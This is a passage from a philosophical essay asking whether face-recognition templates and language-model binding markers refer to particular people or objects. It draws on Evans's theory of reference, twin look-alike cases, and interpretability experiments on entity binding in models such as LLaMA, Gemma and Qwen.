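Evans counted only look-alikes within a thinker's area of search. A scanner has no beliefs about where Anna might be, so the obvious substitute is the set of people who might come to the door. If 1,000 unrelated women use the gym, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them matches Anna's template. Close look-alikes outside the family also seem to be rare. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) compared everyone in a set of twin photographs with everyone else, using the similarity of identical twins as the threshold. Very few pairs of different people reached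 it, and most of those that did were identical twins or other relatives. According to Grother, about 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins. So on the limited principle, most people's templates are about them, and Anna's is about her as long as Beth stays away from the gym.

This means Beth could change what the template is about by moving to Anna's town, even though the numbers in the gym's database would stay the same. A supporter of Evans can reply that abilities often depend on surroundings. For example, a villager who recognises the baker by his red beard loses that ability when the baker's red-bearded brother moves in.

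The limited principle has more trouble with mistakes, because a misidentification would count less as a mistake the more often it happened. If Beth turns up once, by a fluke, she may not count as a relevant look-alike, in which case the template is about Anna and the scanner has misidentified Beth. If Beth comes every morning, she is clearly relevant, so the template is no longer about Anna, and it is unclear in what sense the scanner is mistaking Beth for her.

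### The argument from error

This suggests what may be the best argument for causal origin:

1. When the scanner accepts Beth as Anna, it makes an error.
2. If the template were about whoever matches it, it would be about Beth too, and accepting her would be correct. (This is the disjunction problem, which also arose for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.)
3. If the template were about nobody, there would be nobody for the scanner to mistake Beth for.
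4. So the template must already be about Anna when Beth arrives, even though the scanner cannot tell them apart.
5. The only relevant difference between the twins is that the template comes from Anna's face, so its origin must be what makes it about her.

NIST's practice supports the first step. When Hanaoka and colleagues compare two photographs, the correct answer depends only on whether the same person was in front of the camera both times, however similar the faces are. If they deleted every name from their files, a match between a photograph of Anna and one of Beth would still be false.

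Evans could accept all of this except the third step. On his view, a false match would show that the information in the template is of Anna, just as the amnesiac's memory is of Tuesday's ball. It would not show that the system has singled her out.

A shoe print shows how an error can occur even if the template isn't about anyone in Evans's sense. Suppose a detective makes a plaster cast of a print and finds that a suspect's shoe fits it, but another shoe of the same make, with the same wear, left the print. The detective concludes that the suspect's shoe left the print, and this is false because of the print's history. Only the detective has mistaken one shoe for another, since the cast is just the evidence for that conclusion.

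In the same way, the error at the gym could be in the system's verdict that Anna is at the door. The argument from error shows that something must already be about Anna, but that could be the verdict or the gym's records rather than the vector.

### Does the name on the record supply the referent?

The gym's database stores Anna's template next to her name and membership number. Perhaps only the name refers to Anna, and the system just uses the template to decide when to apply the name.

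In the ordinary case we can't tell, because the name and the photograph both lead to Anna. But if Beth goes to the gym on enrolment day with Anna's documents and the gym photographs Beth by mistake, the name leads to Anna and the photograph leads to Beth.

| Face in the enrolment photograph | Name on the record | Who is at the door | Same person as in the photograph? | Person named on the record? |
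|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Anna | Yes | Yes |
| Anna | Anna | Beth | No | No |
| Beth | Anna | Anna | No | Yes |
| Beth | Anna | Beth | Yes | No |

The scanner opens the door in all four cases. In the third, NIST would count a false match, even though the gym lets in the right woman. In the fourth, the comparison is correct, but the gym lets in a stranger. So whose face the template came from determines whether the comparison is right, while the record determines whether the gym's decision is right.

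Passport fraud distinguishes the standards in a different way. Grother describes how an applicant can submit a morph, a picture that blends two faces, so that an accomplice can travel on the same passport. The template at the border then comes from both people, so its origin does not show that the guards should let through only the person to whom the country issued the passport.

The user's purpose can also change what counts as a correct decision. If the gym starts a family membership and agrees to admit Beth on Anna's record, opening the door for Beth is no longer a mistake. The template is unchanged and still comes from Anna's face alone.

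But a label can't always supply the referent. Grother points out that a database can attach any information to a picture, and one invented entry in his example is an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005. Millions of people were in London that day. If a search led investigators to the twin of the person in the picture, they would have the wrong person, but only because the other twin was photographed. The label picks out one person only if we read it as "the unknown person in this photograph", which relies on the photograph's origin.

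The name on the record also can't change whose photograph the template came from, just as a caption can't change which bridge a photograph shows. The reply therefore works for the gym's decision but not for the template itself. It is also less useful for language models, because the gym's software uses the name on the record, for example to display "Welcome, Anna", while a model doesn't use a researcher's label for a feature. If the feature is about a particular object, that must be because of its history or its role in the model.

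### Swapping the templates

Suppose Beth joins the gym too. Each twin types in her membership number at the door, and the scanner compares her face with the template on her record. It accepts either twin on either record. One night a technician accidentally swaps the two templates. The next morning, Anna and Beth type in their numbers and walk in as usual.

On the photograph model, Anna's record now contains a template that is about Beth, so whenever Anna comes in, the scanner wrongly matches her face with her sister's, and nobody notices. If the name on the record determines the referent, the template on Anna's record is still about Anna, so each vector changed its referent overnight. On Russell's Principle, strict or limited, no referent has changed, because neither template was ever about either twin.

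A swap could leave the system full of errors without having any effect on it, because facts about history don't have to show up in the present. Suppose the twins' parents put two school portraits in the wrong frames. They might never find out, and each portrait would still be of the girl who sat for it.

They might also show up later. Grother advises owners to replace their algorithms regularly, and a new network needs new templates, which the gym would calculate from its stored photographs. Suppose the technician had swapped the photographs along with the templates, and the new network could detect the mole on Beth's cheek. The scanner would start turning both twins away because each record contained the other twin's picture. But the swap would cause trouble only because of the mole, a difference between the pictures that the old network ignored. If the twins were perfect duplicates, no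 future network would reveal the swap.

The hardest case for the photograph model is a swap of two identical templates. Real photographs would almost never produce identical templates, but it is possible in principle. A computer swaps two lists by copying each into the other's place, so here it would overwrite every number with the same number and leave the database unchanged. On the photograph model, the templates on the two records would still have exchanged referents, because each would now derive from the other twin's photograph. If the software had first checked whether the lists were equal and skipped the copying, the templates would have kept their referents.

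A defender of causal origin can accept that identical templates are about different twins, just as identical signatures can be by different people. But this difference in what the templates are about explains nothing about what the scanner does, now or later. It matters only to someone who wants to know which twin's photograph a template came from, and that person would have to check the file's history, because the numbers in the two templates are the same.

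## People and objects that exist only in the prompt

A language model can distinguish between objects that may not exist, whereas the gym's scanner could not tell Anna from Beth, although both women exist and we know whose photograph the template came from. Suppose a user types: "There is a plain wooden box on the table. Beside it is another plain wooden box. Sam puts a coin in the first box." The table, the boxes and Sam may not exist, and until Sam adds the coin, the boxes differ only in where the text mentions them. If the user then asks what is in the second box, a good model will not say a coin.

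Training can give a model a neuron for Barack Obama, but not one for a box that exists only in the prompt. If a prompt describes two boxes, one with a coin in it, the model has to construct a way to distinguish them while it processes the prompt. Researchers call this binding, because the model has to connect the coin with one box and not the other.

### Exchanging the markers

Most later work starts from an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt (2023) in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a marker, called a binding ID, to its activations for each name and each country, with one marker for Alice and France and another for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country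 whose marker matches his.

If the model really does add the marker, its activations for a country *a* in pair *k* are

$$h(a,k)=f(a)+b(k)$$

where *f*(*a*) depends only on the country and *b*(*k*) is the marker for that pair. With pairs numbered from 0, subtracting the activations for a country in the first pair from those for the same country in the second gives

$$h(a,1)-h(a,0)=b(1)-b(0)$$

The country cancels out, leaving the difference between the markers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, then added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. This should swap the markers, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, still gave the answer the original text supports.

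| Where the researchers exchanged the markers | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of markers exchanged the answers, and exchanging both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The markers seem to contain little or nothing about Alice or France. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the markers, and accuracy fell to about chance, which is 33 per cent. When they substituted markers from a different task about coloured shapes, accuracy rose to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for markers from the original task. The distance between markers also matters. When they moved two markers close together, the model confused the pairs and its accuracy fell to nearly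 50 per cent, which is chance for two pairs.

They found such markers in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, though one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

### What later studies changed

Later work tied the markers more closely to order. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used short stories, such as one in which a character fills a container with beer and another character then fills a different container with coffee. They asked Llama-3-70B a question whose answer was "coffee". They replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with its state from another story, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink.

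Transplanting the state between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model output "beer", the first drink in its own story. A state that contained the answer would have made it output "tea", which happened only after layer 56. So the model apparently computes whether the answer is the first or second drink before it retrieves the drink itself.

Order is less reliable in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". To find an answer, a model might use the order of the entries, the name in the question, or a pointer to the answer word. The researchers transplanted states between lists arranged so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the middle of a list of 20 entries, order alone explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour of a small Gemma 2 model. A formula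 combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

This suggests that models rely heavily on names when order becomes unreliable. A model should therefore be much worse at tracking twenty plain wooden boxes than twenty people with different names.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how a model's state changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the model's state in a new list with different names and contents. In lists of four facts, this moved the answer to the intended fact in 84 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did. The same internal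 difference between "first" and "second" can therefore redirect answers across unrelated prompts, although much less reliably in Llama.

### A marker is like "the former"

The marker for a first item attaches to Alice in one prompt and to a wooden box in another. It distinguishes the items within a prompt very well, but it does not distinguish Alice from the box. It also has no dominant source, like Gemma 2's feature for known entities. The marker therefore has no referent of its own under either Evans's requirement or a causal-origin account.

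A marker resembles the phrase "the former", which is about a particular thing only on a particular occasion. If a marker is ever about Alice, it is only as part of the model's state while the model processes one prompt about her. Whether the marker is about her then depends partly on where that prompt came from.

### One text, three histories

Suppose three people each type the same two sentences into a model: "Mara Lind repairs violins in Bergen. Her brother Tomas keeps bees." The first person is starting a novel, and the second is describing two neighbours. The third is also making up a story, but by coincidence there is a violin repairer in Bergen called Mara Lind whose brother Tomas keeps bees. All three prompts have the same tokens, so they produce the same activations in the model. Any difference in what the activations are about must come from outside the model.

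| Who typed the sentences | Whom the sentences fit | Referent of "Mara" on a causal-origin account | Whom the model is thinking of, according to Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist | Nobody | No real person | No real person |
| A neighbour | The neighbour's Mara | The neighbour's Mara | The neighbour's Mara, if the model can single her out |
| A novelist, by coincidence | A real Mara | No real person | No real person |

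On a causal-origin account, the second prompt refers to Mara because the user knows her and the model's state derives from what the user wrote about her. This causal chain is much shorter than the one that connects a model to Peano through its training text. In the other two cases, the chain ends with an author's invention. The real Mara in the third case had no influence on the story, so it fits her only by coincidence.

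Evans agrees about the first and third cases, because he also requires a source. The first is like the traveller's mirage, and the third is like the dream that happened to fit a real clown.

The novelist's Mara could have a referent if fictional characters are real but abstract things that authors create, as Kripke and some other philosophers hold. The model's state could then be about a character, with the author's writing as its source. But an abstract character can't repair violins, so this still wouldn't be a thought about a woman in Bergen. Evans instead treated talk about characters as a kind of make-believe.

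### Two boxes on a real table

The second case becomes harder for Evans if the user is describing two plain wooden boxes on a real table. Suppose the user was looking at the left box while typing the first sentence and the right box while typing the second. The model can discriminate between the boxes as items in the text, but not between the boxes on the table, because if the user showed it a photograph of the table, it could not tell which box each sentence described.

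On a causal-origin account, the model's state for the first box is about the left-hand box, because that box prompted the sentence. On Evans's account, the model is in the same position as the man who remembers a steel ball but can't tell it from another one. So even perfect results in a binding experiment would not show the kind of discrimination Evans requires.

The model might represent the left-hand box as "the box that the user mentioned first", which fits only that box. On the more generous readings of Evans, such a description would be enough. A marker that encodes order of mention supplies part of the description. But the model would also need to represent the user as someone whose words are about things outside the conversation, and the binding experiments do not test for this.

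### Does the model register that a story is a story?

A model might treat Mara differently if the prompt said she was a character in a film. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a small set of directions that determined which colour the model gave. Directions they had trained to control hypothetical cases also worked for beliefs, fiction and the past. This transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models, on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the kind of context used for training.

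These models therefore have an internal tag for what is true in reality rather than in a painting or in someone's opinion. But the tag depends on the wording of the prompt, and a novelist can write "in reality, the cup is blue" about a cup that doesn't exist.

A hypothetical thought can also be about a real person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes believing that something is true from supposing it. If we suppose that Obama lost the 2008 election, our supposition is still about Obama. So a model's tag for fiction could reveal its attitude to what the prompt describes without revealing whether any real person is involved.

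### An item or a place in the text?

The text exists in all three of Mara's cases. Perhaps a marker is about a sentence or a position in the prompt rather than anything the prompt describes. Zhou calls what the model uses to find a fact "a place in the context, not a meaning". The sentence is also a candidate that easily fits both theories, because it causes the marker and the model can distinguish it from the next sentence.

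But people also remember where a book introduced a character and use this to find the character again, even though the character is not a page. To decide between the two views, we need cases in which the place in the text changes while the item described stays the same, or the reverse.

Some results rule out the simplest version, in which the marker is just a token position. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions that the model assigned to the two names, its answers hardly changed. When Zhou put unrelated text between facts, the model's state followed the order of the facts more than their distance in tokens, especially in Qwen.

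Another of Zhou's tests supports a different version of the place view. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person mentioned but belongs to the second fact. After a question about a person in such a text, the model's state was usually closer to its usual state for the number of that person's fact than to its usual state for the person's own number. This held in at least 96 per cent of cases in all three models. Alice and Bob share a fact, so a marker for the fact's number can't by itself distinguish them, which makes it a poor candidate for being about one person.

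There is also evidence on the other side. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts with several facts about each person, for example that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In two models, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction corresponding to the person and the other to the relation, such as birthplace or residence. The activations for Phoenix and Perm therefore shared something that marked both cities as Sean's. The grid mostly survived when the researchers omitted or reordered some of the later facts.

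The results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhou measured the model's state after a question, while Dai and colleagues measured it at the words that supply the answers. And in the example above, the facts about Sean come before those about Jose, so what Phoenix and Perm share could mark one part of the text.

A better test of whether the markers track people or sentences would use a text that returns to an earlier person, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear. Alice drinks the milk." If the milk gets the same marker as the apple, the markers track people, and if it gets a third marker, they track sentences.

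A text could also reveal that two apparent people are one: "The woman in the red hat bought a ticket. The doctor missed the train. The woman in the red hat was the doctor." The first two sentences turn out to be about the same woman, though they are still different sentences. If the markers track people, exchanging the marker on one description should now affect the model's answers about the other.

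Studying changes over time would help too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier binding studies covered only fixed situations. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines a swap of contents between two boxes, but only with lettered boxes and a single swap. Models can certainly track more than this. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that large enough models are more accurate than people at tracking entities through a story. However, that result is evidence only about the models' answers, and the markers may be only part of how they track entities.

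Even if the markers track items, that wouldn't show the items are real. Dai and colleagues compare their grid to a linguistic theory that uses variables to represent a text about a table and a brush, as in "table(*x*), brush(*y*)". Evans also used variables to represent the content of a photograph. The variables distinguish the table from the brush whether or not either exists, and only the history of the text can connect the variables to a real table and brush.

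### A new name for Robespierre

In all these cases the user supplied the names. A model can also give something a name that no earlier speaker has used for it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this the novel reference problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald argue as follows:

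1. If language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, they are like photocopiers or libraries, and their words can refer only by borrowing reference from people.
2. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
3. Presumably nobody used that name for Robespierre in the training text, so the model can't have borrowed its reference from earlier uses of the name.
4. Either the name borrows its reference in some other way, or the model has something like an intention to use it for Robespierre.

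They think the intention is the simpler explanation. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Someone who takes this theory seriously should therefore treat the new name as evidence, though not proof, that the model has intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald consider an appeal to the reader the most promising reply. Cappelen and Dever hold that what a system's output means can depend on how its users would understand it, and readers of the description would take "Marion Starlight" to be Robespierre. But readers could also understand words that the wind had written in sand, and those words would mean no more than the pattern the ants left. The reply needs some way to distinguish the model from the wind without attributing intentions to the model.

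Evans's notion of a dominant source offers a way to do this. What the model wrote about the pamphlet and the Committee presumably derives from texts about Robespierre, whereas marks made by the wind derive from nothing he did. "Marion Starlight" could therefore refer to him through this information, even though the name is new. The third step of the argument rules out a chain of earlier uses of the name, but not this connection.

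Researchers could test whether the connection exists when the model first writes the name by sampling many continuations from immediately after "Marion Starlight". If every continuation described Robespierre, the connection probably already existed at that point. If some described Robespierre and others described Marie Curie, the name had no settled referent until later sentences gave it one. In a model with an entity cell for Robespierre, researchers could also suppress the cell and see whether the description of Starlight got worse.

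Lederman and Mahowald add a harder example, which they expect models to manage but did not test. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes them by name. If it names a tower "Flim", no training text can contain information about that tower. But the tower is in the conversation, and what the model later writes about Flim can depend on it. The model may also be able to tell the tower from every other part of the picture by its place in the text, which in this case is the object itself. The state the model uses to track Flim could then satisfy both Evans and a defender of causal origin.
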